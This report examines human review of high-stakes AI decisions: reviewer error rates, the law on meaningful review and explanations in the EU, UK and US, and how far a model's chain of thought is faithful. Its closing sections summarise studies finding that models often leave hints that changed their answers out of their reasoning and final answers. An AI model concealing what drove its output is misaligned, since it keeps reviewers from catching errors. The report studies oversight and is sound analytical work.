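# Human review of high-stakes AI decisions when reviewers see only part of the model's reasoning

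## What a reviewer of an AI decision does

In human review of an AI decision, a person, called the reviewer, examines an AI system's output in a particular case and can let it stand, change it or send it back. Courts, welfare offices, hospitals and insurers use human review where a mistake can deprive someone of liberty, income or treatment. Two or more reviewers who judge the same case and combine their judgements form a panel.

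Review is a form of human oversight, which Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough to show that it works. They also warn that oversight can add inaccuracies and biases of its own. Judging whether a given review helps partly means counting the harms it prevents and the errors it adds.

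### An insurer's model recommends a refusal

In an invented case, a dermatologist asks a health insurer to approve an injected drug for a patient with severe psoriasis before treatment starts, a step US insurers call prior authorization. The plan pays for the drug only if two older, cheaper drugs have failed. The insurer gives a language model the dermatologist's form, forty pages of notes and scanned letters from the patient's record, the insurer's own pharmacy claims and the coverage rule. The model outputs a recommendation to refuse, a confidence score of 0.83 and a three-sentence rationale: the plan covers the diagnosis, the claims contain one earlier drug, and the rule requires two.

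The patient did take a second drug, three years ago, while another company insured her, so the refusal is wrong. This insurer has no claim for the drug, and the only evidence of it is a scanned letter on page 31 of the record.

Before its final answer, the model also wrote two pages of intermediate text, called a chain of thought, in which it worked through the record. In the line that matters most here, the model wrote that a scanned letter was too faint to read. The reviewer, a physician on the insurer's staff, never sees that line, because her screen shows only the recommendation, the score, the three sentences and a link to the record. Reviewers often see only part of a model's reasoning, as in this case.

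The physician may uphold the refusal, override it and approve the drug, or choose something in between, such as a three-month trial. She may also send the request back for a missing document or escalate it, which means passing it to another or more senior reviewer under a stated rule. If she finds the letter, she could add the second drug to the input and run the model again. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) lists both changing inputs and overwriting decisions as ways to intervene. According to Gaube and colleagues, the power to intervene depends on understanding enough to recognise that action is needed and having enough control to take it. The physician has enough control, but whether she understands enough depends on whether she opens the record and reads as far as page 31.

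Insurers already use similar tools. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in its brief *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) that insurance regulators surveyed 93 insurers in 16 states, and that 84% of respondents use AI or machine learning for tasks that include prior authorization.

### Before the decision, on appeal, or afterwards

The timing of a review determines which cases reach the reviewer and how useful an override is. In the example, the physician acts before the refusal takes effect, so she sees every refusal the model recommends, and the patient never hears of a mistake she catches.

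By the time of an appeal, the refusal has already gone out, and the patient may have spent weeks without the drug. The reviewer sees only cases in which somebody objected, and the objection may include a document that the model never had. KFF describes two stages in US private insurance, an internal appeal to the plan and then an external review by a body independent of it. Appeals do not reveal mistaken approvals, which nobody contests, or wrongful refusals that the patient accepts.

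An audit examines a sample of closed cases, perhaps months later, which is too late to help many of the people in the sample. It measures how well the model and its reviewers perform, so that the insurer can retrain the model, rewrite the instructions or withdraw the tool. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, as distinct from real-time oversight, in which a person stops or changes a single output before it does harm. Outsiders can also conduct audits. KFF notes that Texas allows its insurance commissioner to inspect an insurer's automated review system at any time. An audit meant to measure the reviewers must include cases where they upheld the model's decision, because any errors they missed are in those cases.

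Insurers call a review "prospective", "concurrent" or "retrospective" according to whether it takes place before, during or after the care, rather than the decision. A retrospective review of a hospital bill can therefore be the first decision anyone makes about it.

### Four results and a break-even point

In this report, the right answer in a case is the one the plan's rules give when applied to the complete record. Real files are not always clear, and competent physicians may read the same file differently. Under this definition, the model's output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either upholds or overrides it.

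If the reviewer upholds a correct output, nothing changes. If she overrides a wrong one, she corrects an error. Upholding a wrong output is a missed error, as when the physician stops reading at page 10. She may also override a correct output, for instance because a moving letter from the patient persuades her to approve the drug although the patient has tried nothing else. This is a false override, which people easily forget if they assume review can only remove errors.

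Two rates describe a reviewer's record. The detection rate, d, is the share of wrong outputs that she corrects. The false override rate, f, is the share of right outputs that she wrongly replaces. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) similarly treats oversight as signal detection, a theory psychologists use to study tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, with hits and false alarms counted separately. Neither rate means much alone. In a decision between two options, for example, a reviewer who overrides every output has a d of 100% but also an f of 100%. A panel has its own d and f, which may differ from those of its members.

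Now let p be the model's error rate, and take a decision with two possible answers, so that overriding a wrong output always yields the right one. Out of N cases the model gets p·N wrong. Review removes p·d·N of these errors and adds (1 − p)·f·N new ones. Total errors fall only if

p·d > (1 − p)·f.

The inequality still holds with more than two possible answers, as long as d excludes cases in which the reviewer replaces one wrong answer with another.

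Suppose the model recommends 1,000 refusals and 10% of them are wrong. The reviewer detects 40% of the wrong ones and overrides 5% of the correct ones.

| Model's output | Reviewer upholds | Reviewer overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 855 | 45 | 900 |
| Wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Without review, there are 100 errors. The reviewer corrects 40 of them but introduces 45 new ones by overriding right outputs, which raises the total to 105. She is eight times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one, but right outputs are nine times as common, so she overrides more right outputs than wrong ones.

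Rearranging the same inequality shows that a reviewer reduces errors only when the model's error rate, p, exceeds f/(d + f), here about 11%. Over 1,000 cases, with d and f unchanged, the same physician would reduce errors from 200 to 160 when reviewing a model that errs 20% of the time, but increase them from 20 to 61 when reviewing one that errs 2% of the time. For review to keep reducing errors as models improve, the reviewer must get better at telling correct decisions from incorrect ones, or a rule must send her only the doubtful cases.

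Experiments have found similar rates. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode incorrect AI advice in 40.0% of trials when it came without an explanation and 37.7% when it came with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In *Misplaced Trust* (2020), participants who identified animals and compared crowd sizes with the help of a model disagreed with 28.7% of its incorrect recommendations and 9.5% of its correct ones. If every disagreement with an incorrect recommendation led to the right answer, these participants would reduce total errors only if the model was wrong in more than about 25% of cases. Neither task is much like reviewing claims, so this figure is an illustration, not an estimate for physicians.

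*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied how professionals at a child maltreatment hotline screen calls with the help of a risk score. The screeners followed the tool less often when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of risk, even though an override needed a supervisor's approval. Their d was therefore higher than their f, but this does not show that total errors fell, because that also depends on p.

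### When errors differ in cost

The sum of 105 counts all errors equally, but they are seldom equally bad. Every output under review in the example is a refusal, so the model's 100 errors are all wrongful refusals and the reviewer's 45 are all wrongful approvals. A wrongful refusal denies a patient with a painful disease the treatment her plan covers, while a wrongful approval costs the insurer the price of a drug.

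If W is the harm from a wrongful refusal and A is the harm from a wrongful approval, review reduces total harm when p·d·W > (1 − p)·f·A. In the example, this is 40W > 45A, so review is worthwhile if a wrongful refusal is more than 12.5% worse than a wrongful approval. If it is five times as bad, review reduces the total harm from 500A to 345A, even though it increases the number of errors.

Weighing errors by the harm they cause can also count against review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, which raises detention rates. When such an override is wrong, it jails someone who should have been released. An institution that defends its review as a way to reduce harm therefore has to state which error it considers worse and check which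 error its reviewers tend to make.

Reviewers' time also costs money. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for machine-read entries in financial documents that also applies here. If an output is correct with probability q, an error costs L, a review costs c and a share r of reviewed outputs is still wrong afterwards, then review has the lower expected loss only if q < 1 − r − c/L. Since 1 − q is the error rate p, review must cut the error rate by more than c/L. At 30 dollars a review and 1,500 dollars an error, that is two percentage points. For the 1,000 refusals, r is 10.5% and p is 10%, so if all errors cost the same, review raises the expected loss even when the physician's time is free. Setting c to zero and substituting p·(1 − d) + (1 − p)·f for r gives the earlier break-even condition.

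More time can in turn raise d. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured this on an AI reviewer that checked AI-written drafts with planted defects. The reviewer caught none of the defective drafts with no look-ups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. This isn't direct evidence about people, who tire and skim in their own ways, but it illustrates why a detection rate means little unless we know how much checking went into it.

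### What the reviewer thought first

The rates d and f do not show why a reviewer upheld a wrong output. The physician may have read the file and reached the same wrong conclusion as the model. Or she may have found the letter and believed that the patient qualified, but then deferred to a score of 0.83. Deference means adopting the model's output because it came from the model, and it is overreliance when the output is wrong. Much of it comes from automation bias, the general tendency to follow automated suggestions and neglect evidence against them.

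To tell a shared mistake from deference, somebody has to record the reviewer's judgement before she sees the model's. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on such a record:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the AI's answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was first right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the first answer.

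A reviewer who always knew whether to believe the AI or their own first judgement would score 100% on both measures. Neither counts cases in which that first judgement agrees with the AI. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that nobody can tell in such a case whether the person relied on the AI or held the same opinion independently.

Suppose the physician writes down a first judgement in 200 cases and agrees with the model in 140. In 40 of the other 60, she is wrong and the model is right. She switches to the model's answer in 30 of those 40, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. In the remaining 20, she is right and the model is wrong. She keeps her own answer in 10 of them, so her relative self-reliance is 50%.

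These measures split d into two factors. If the decision has two options and a reviewer who initially agrees with the model never changes her mind, d is the share of the model's errors on which her first judgement was right, multiplied by her relative self-reliance. A d of 40% can come from a physician who was right at first in half of the cases the model got wrong and kept her answer in 80% of those. She needs better evidence or more training. The same d can come from a physician who was right at first in 80% of the cases the model got wrong but abandoned her answer in half of those. She already had what she needed, and more evidence of the same sort may not help her. The false override rate is likewise the share of the model's right answers on which the reviewer's first judgement was wrong, multiplied by the share of those cases in which she failed to switch.

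Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online to sort hotel reviews into genuine and fake. Participants who saw the AI's advice without an explanation had a relative AI reliance of 29.6% and a relative self-reliance of 71.9%. They rejected good advice far more often than they accepted bad advice, even though they were right only 55.5% of the time on their own. However, the researchers had chosen the reviews so that the AI, which was normally 86% accurate, misclassified half of them, an error rate that few working reviewers encounter.

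Most research on the subject now records participants' judgements before they see the AI's advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 did this. Participants were lay people or crowd workers in 20 of the 22. An insurer whose screen opens with the AI's recommendation to refuse does not record its physicians' first judgements, so it cannot calculate either measure for them.

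## What the law requires of the reviewer and of the explanation

Many laws require a person to take part in decisions that software could make alone, but few define how much that person must do. Even a reviewer who upholds every output without opening a file has, in one sense, taken part. Courts in Amsterdam and Luxembourg, and legislators in Europe and the United States, have tried to distinguish such reviews from real ones. They have also had to decide how much of a model's reasoning people outside the company that runs it may see.

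### Article 22 and the token reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

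A reviewer can therefore come in at two points. If someone reviews the output before it takes effect, the decision may no longer be "solely" automated, in which case Article 22 does not apply. If nobody does, a reviewer has to be available afterwards for people who object. The first option tempts organisations to appoint a reviewer and ask very little of them. European data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines revised in 2018. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises them as requiring human involvement to be more than symbolic and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

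### Uber's risk team

Four drivers tested that standard in an Amsterdam court after Uber's software flagged possible fraud and the company deactivated their accounts. They lost on this point at first. According to WageIndicator's March 2021 case summary, the judge held that the deactivations involved human intervention because two employees of Uber's risk team had to agree on each one.

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took the opposite view. Uber maintained that members of its Kraków team had investigated every case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023* summary reports that the judges found Uber had not shown this to be much more than a "purely symbolic act". Nobody at Uber had heard the drivers, and the judges had no example of the team speaking to a driver after the first block and using the conversation to decide whether to make it permanent. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*,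 a law firm's summary, also reports that the court treated the deactivations as solely automated.

The first judge accepted a procedure on paper, but the appeal judges expected Uber to provide evidence of what the employees had done, which is a much harder test to pass. Even this test doesn't measure whether the employees' decisions were accurate. A team that phoned every driver, listened, and confirmed the software's suspicion each time might well have satisfied the court, no matter how many of those suspicions were false.

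Winning on this point gave the drivers access to the reasons for decisions. Metikoš reports that in these cases, and in a parallel one against the ride-hailing company Ola, the court required the companies to disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand why the decision went against them. The court rejected one driver's request. After Uber did not comply, a court imposed 584,000 euros in penalties in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*.

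But the court also held that the GDPR's right to an explanation covers only solely automated decisions. Metikoš objects that an algorithm can be crucial to a decision even when a human formally makes it, and points out that the Austrian data protection authority had read the same provision more broadly in 2020. Under the Amsterdam court's reading, a company that adds a real reviewer no longer has to explain its algorithm to the affected person under this provision.

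In the most prominent decision against Uber in 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros for automatically deactivating accounts between 2018 and 2022, after complaints from 171 French drivers. Uber has appealed, and there is no final court decision, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations, as Newsbeast's *Ολλανδία* reports. Because the authority found that no human had been involved, the fine does little to clarify how much a reviewer must do. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's January 2026 ruling on Uber concerned whether drivers are employees, according to Eurofound's *Uber ruling Dutch court rejects blanket employee status for drivers*. A new collective action relies on Article 22. In WIE International's *Uittreksel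 van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, a foundation acting for drivers alleges that Uber sets pay and allocates rides without human intervention, but no court has yet ruled on that claim.

### When the score is the decision

The person who signs the decision sometimes works for a different company from the one that owns the model. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for the probability that someone will repay. A lender refused a woman, OQ, a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders made the actual decisions.

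The judges held that calculating the score was an automated decision under Article 22. They read "decision" broadly, as anything that significantly affects a person, and relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant had a poor score. Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency cannot treat its own work as mere preparation for the lender's decision. The judges also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

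They also argued that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation only from the bank, which generally does not have one. SCHUFA does have one, but would not have to give it to her. The ruling closes this gap for the applicant, but it does not help a bank employee who reviews applications using a score with no account of what went into it.

The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A lender might follow a score in 98% of cases because its staff defer to it, or because they check carefully and the score is nearly always right, and the legal test does not distinguish between the two. It is also unclear how far the ruling reaches beyond its facts. In the invented example of the psoriasis patient, the physician and the model serve the same insurer, so there is no other company to treat as the one that decides. An EU court could still apply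 the ruling's reasoning if physicians upheld nearly every refusal the model recommended.

### An explanation that contradicted the outcome

The Court of Justice of the European Union returned to the reasons for automated decisions in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but the score and other information it sent her indicated very good credit standing. Her case is a plain example of poor faithfulness, meaning that the stated reason poorly matches what produced the output.

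An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value that each factor received and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The agency would also have to supply a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The complexity of a system does not excuse a company from explaining it. The judges linked these requirements to Article 22, because people cannot contest a decision effectively if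 they do not understand the reasons for it.

The words "actually applied" rule out a plausible explanation invented afterwards. But because the explanation must also be brief, a lawful one will usually be partial reasoning, meaning that it leaves out something that influenced the output. For the psoriasis patient, one sentence could be enough, saying that the model would have recommended approval if a second earlier drug had been on file. The patient knows about the second drug and could object at once. The model's two pages of chain of thought would probably fail the test, yet they contain the remark about an illegible letter that would have led the physician to check page 31. An explanation can therefore be good enough for the person affected and still omit what the reviewer needs.

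The agency's main defence was trade secrecy, as SCHUFA's and Uber's had been. Metikoš reports that the Amsterdam court had refused to let Uber and Ola withhold everything, because disclosing only part of the information would protect their secrets well enough. The Court of Justice ruled that a company that considers the information secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever it would reveal a trade secret, because a country may not decide the outcome in advance.

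This procedure lets an outsider compare the explanation with the computation, which no affected person could do alone. But it is slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019, and more than five years later she was still trying to get that decision enforced. The outsider is also an official or a judge handling a dispute, and the procedure gives no right of access to staff at the phone company, who might have caught the contradiction before refusing her.

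### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 does address the person at the screen. Under Article 14, companies that supply a high-risk AI system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
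- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. These duties come closer than the GDPR to entitling the reviewer to the system's reasons, since nobody can interpret an output correctly without some idea of how it was reached. But they do not create a right to the reasons in a particular case, and a supplier could argue that a confidence score, a three-sentence explanation and a good manual are enough. Reviewers who know about automation bias may also still defer to the system.

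Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. Those are the fields where a false match can do the most damage. Uber's risk team also had two people agree, but separate verification matters because a second person who merely countersigns the first one's conclusion adds little.

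Article 86 gives the affected person the right to ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers adverse decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk systems that the Act lists by use. It applies even when the decision is not solely automated, so it partly fills the gap that Metikoš identified. The list includes credit scoring and the assessment of eligibility for public benefits, including healthcare, but it mentions private health insurance only for risk assessment and pricing, so a private insurer's tool for refusing individual treatments may fall outside it.

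The Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, gave organisations more time to prepare. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody has explained how to comply with the oversight requirement or who exactly the person in the loop should be. Article 26 partly answers who that person should be, but leaves companies to work out how to comply.

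### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 distinguishes real from token review by treating a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. Ministers can specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

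The Act is also more permissive than the EU's rule. It allows most significant decisions to be fully automated if people receive information about them and can make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records, still face stricter limits, so a British insurer with a model like the one in the example would need either a meaningful review or a specific legal ground.

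Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights considered what "meaningful" means in its report of 14 September 2026, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, and concluded that the mere presence of a person is not enough. According to Crick (2026) in *Human rights in the loop*, the committee's view is that the reviewer should have enough information and independence to reach an objective opinion, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that opinion in the time available.

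A reviewer who sees only the model's conclusion and rationale could hardly meet the committee's standard, because they would have little besides the output on which to base an opinion. But the standard is not law; the committee made recommendations to the government, including a risk-based AI bill and an independent statutory oversight body.

### Denials of care in US states

Some US states go further than Europe by requiring a specific type of professional to make the decision. Arizona's House Bill 2175, in force since July 2026, requires an insurer's medical director to individually review every denial based on medical necessity before it is issued. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source.

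California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids software to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Texas bars reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination, even in part. The Texas ban raises a question much like the one in SCHUFA, whether a recommendation that physicians almost always follow is already part of the determination.

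These statutes direct the reviewer to the patient's record instead of the model's reasons. In the psoriasis case, the record is the right place to look because it includes the missing drug. But the model's output can still determine where a hurried physician looks first, and an insurer could comply without showing her how the model analyzed the record.

Patients may be able to see more of the model's reasoning than the reviewer does. Under federal rules for employer health plans, someone whose claim is denied can obtain, free of charge, all documents and information relevant to the claim, including anything generated while making the decision. That wording could cover a stored chain of thought, though a court might read it more narrowly.

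### Who gets the reasons, and who must prove that review works

| Rule | Reasons for the reviewer | Reasons for the affected person | Proof that review catches errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | No express right | Yes, if the decision is solely automated | None |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 86 | Means to interpret the output | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None |
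| UK Act of 2025 | No express right | Information about a solely automated decision | None |
| Arizona HB 2175 | No express right | Only through other claims rules | None |
| California SB 1120 | The patient's record, not the model's reasons | Only through other claims rules | Periodic review of the tool, not of the reviewer |

The physician in the earlier example, who added more errors than she removed, could meet every requirement in Arizona's law by reading each file, forming her own judgement and relying on no one else's recommendation. If the insurer never measures her performance, neither it nor the regulator will learn that her reviews increase the total number of errors. California requires a review of the tool's performance, which could show the model's error rate but not the reviewer's.

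### Whether oversight rules protect faulty systems

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that laws requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things that experimental evidence indicates people cannot do reliably, such as judging when an algorithm is wrong. That alone would make the policies ineffective. They do harm, he argues, because the promise of human oversight reassures the public, which lets agencies adopt faulty or controversial algorithms that might otherwise have met resistance. When something goes wrong, the policies also shift attention from those who built or bought the system to the employee who approved its output.

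He would therefore reverse the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

One reply is that reviewers are there for more than catching errors. *Humans in the Loop*, a 2023 article by Crootof and colleagues that Crick cites, distinguishes several roles for the person in an automated process, including correcting errors, justifying decisions, taking responsibility for them, slowing the process down and serving as the point of contact for the people affected. A patient with proof of a second drug needs somebody with the power to reopen the case, even if the model is more accurate than its reviewers on average, because the model never had the proof.

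This defence is strongest for reviews on appeal, where the affected person brings new information. It is weaker when a reviewer works through a queue before anyone has objected. The main benefit there is supposed to be fewer errors, so Green's demand for evidence applies in full. The argument from responsibility is also conditional. Crick cites the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who hold that a system's behaviour should be traceable to people who can understand their role and answer for the consequences. A physician who never saw that the model could not read a letter is poorly placed to answer for the letter's omission. If her signature still makes her responsible, the rule has produced the misplaced blame that Green describes.

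The right to contest a decision can also be mainly a formality. An organisation that defends its reviews by pointing to this right should be able to report how many people appeal, how long they wait and how often the reviewer changes the original decision.

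## How a model's reasoning comes to be only partly visible

In the psoriasis case, both the chain of thought and the short rationale came from a computation that nobody can read directly. The chain of thought may omit what drove the answer. The model's provider usually shortens or withholds it, and the insurer's software then displays only part of what the provider returns.

Only the first of these losses is necessarily a failure of faithfulness. After the other two, everything the reviewer sees may be accurate but still leave out what she needs.

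### Hints that the chain of thought leaves out

Researchers can't check a chain of thought against the computation line by line, so they add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. In the hint test, they ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a cue that points to a wrong option, such as a sentence stating that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model chose A the first time and C the second, they conclude that the cue changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of these changed answers for which the chain of thought acknowledges the cue.

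Anthropic researchers ran this test in 2025 with six types of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and that DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), did so 39% of the time. When training increased a model's use of hints, its chain of thought mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

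In March 2026, Young published a larger version with 12 open-weight models and 498 exam questions, some at graduate level. The five types of hint that added text to the question changed the answer in 10,276 runs, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and was almost unrelated to model size.

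DeepSeek-R1, which both studies tested, had an acknowledgement rate of 39% in the earlier study and 74.8% in the later one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement, so the higher figures don't show that models became more candid in a year.

The measured rate depends heavily on the definition. Young classified the same answers in two ways. One method searched for phrases such as "the professor believes" and put the remaining cases to a vote of three language models. The other had a single model judge in every case whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the professor hint, the first method gave a rate of 97.3% and the second 53.9%. Presumably many chains of thought mention the professor but present the answer as independently reached. Even a bare mention would help a reviewer, because she would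 then know the cue was present.

Rates also depended on the type of hint. By the stricter method, the model acknowledged in its chain of thought 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those presented as its own answer from an earlier conversation. Case files often contain earlier refusals and the opinions of senior doctors, which resemble the two types of hint with the lowest rates. Exam questions are very different from medical records, so these results give reason to suspect that models also leave such influences out of their reasoning about case files, but they can't be used to estimate how often.

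The test also misses some influence. Suppose the psoriasis file contains a note of an earlier refusal. If the model would have recommended refusal without the note, the test detects no effect, even though the note may have made the model less likely to follow up on a faint letter.

Young's most relevant result for reviewers is that a keyword search found the hint mentioned in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young calls this suppression, though brevity could explain much of it, since an exam answer needs few words. Either way, the physician's three-sentence rationale is part of the final answer, where such mentions are less common.

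### Removing one step at a time

The opposite approach starts with a sentence in the reasoning and checks whether the answer depends on it. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, asked 16 models to solve problems step by step. They then deleted one step, gave the model the question with the remaining steps, and recorded whether the answer changed. They call the share of steps whose removal changes the answer "necessity". They also showed the model each step by itself, and call the share of steps that recover the answer alone "sufficiency". Their overall score is

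necessity × (1 − sufficiency).

If a chain has six steps, two of which change the answer when removed and one of which recovers the answer on its own, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. A score near zero means the answer hardly depends on any particular step.

Results varied widely by model and task. Claude Opus 4.6-R answered 93.4% of 486 medical exam questions correctly, yet removing a step changed its answer only 1.7% of the time. Removing a step changed the answer of OpenAI's o4-mini 24.4% of the time on medical questions and between 74% and 88% of the time on five other tasks. Two versions of DeepSeek-R1 scored above 90% on school mathematics but 40% or less when classifying film reviews as positive or negative.

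Working step by step raised the accuracy of Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5 in mathematics by 94 percentage points, but removing any one step changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding" because writing out the steps helps the model even though no single step is essential. They use "decoration" for steps that neither raise accuracy nor matter individually.

The word "decoration" overstates what the test can show, because deleting a step leaves the full question in the model's input. If the deleted step mentions a patient's raised eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, the blood count is still in the question. Low necessity therefore shows that the model didn't need the sentence, but it may still have needed the blood count.

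A model might also have several independent routes to the same answer. Basu and Chakraborty reply that with k routes, necessity could be as high as 1/k, so a necessity of 0.1% would imply an implausible thousand routes. But if each route is sufficient by itself, two are enough to preserve the answer whichever step is removed, so redundancy could still explain the low scores.

High scores do not guarantee quality either. Nvidia's Nemotron-Ultra had a necessity of 73.2% on medical questions but got only 26.2% of them right. A model may score well just because it changes its answer easily. The score also depends on how software extracts the answer. When models sorted news stories by topic, an error in the extraction program initially gave Claude Opus a necessity of 73%, and fixing the error reduced the figure to 3.5%.

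The two tests can give conflicting results for the same model. GPT-OSS-120B had the second-highest rate in Young's hint test, 84.9%, but a necessity of only 0.3% on film reviews and 10.9% on mathematics. A chain of thought can mention a professor's opinion and still contain sentences that the answer doesn't need. To find out whether it can trust a model's stated reasons, an insurer would have to run both tests, preferably on the kind of cases it handles.

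Necessity also depends on the difficulty of the case. Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews with conflicting signals, such as terrible acting but a beautiful story. For three models, necessity was between 28% and 35% on these reviews, compared with between 3% and 18% on reviews with one signal. Disputed files usually contain conflicting evidence, so stated reasons may matter more there than these averages suggest.

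### Flaws that show in the text

Some unfaithful reasoning shows signs that a careful reader can find without rerunning the model. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains of thought from four models on questions in logic, mathematics, biology and general facts. The most common sign was a skipped step, at 24.4% of the signs they recorded, followed by selective explanation, at 19.7%. Selective explanation is similar to what a reviewer sees when a rationale lists the evidence for a refusal but leaves out the evidence against it.

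Unfaithful reasoning was a weak sign that an answer was wrong. The experts judged the reasoning unfaithful in 204 of 393 wrong answers and in 185 of 790 right ones. A reviewer who trusted every answer with apparently faithful reasoning would have accepted 189 of the wrong answers, nearly half. The models were small or are now old. The experts could judge only from the text, so they would have counted a convincing but invented account as faithful.

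### What providers return

An insurer that uses a commercial model over the internet may never receive the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, no setting returns the raw text, but developers can get a summary written by a different model. On 14 models, including Claude Opus 5.5, the insurer's software receives an empty field instead of the summary unless a developer changes the default setting.

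OpenAI likewise withholds the raw reasoning and sends a summary only on request, and it may require an organisation to verify its identity before using summaries with the latest models. Developers must also switch on Google's summaries. Google's Japanese-language guide, *Gemini の思考*, adds that some thought content, such as images, may have no text summary, and that software must be able to handle an empty one. With all three providers, reviewers at an insurer get no summary if the insurer doesn't turn the setting on.

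Anthropic says it returns summaries to prevent misuse. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, which discusses the older models o3 and o4-mini, cites safety. Neither explanation addresses what a reviewer in a hospital or welfare office needs.

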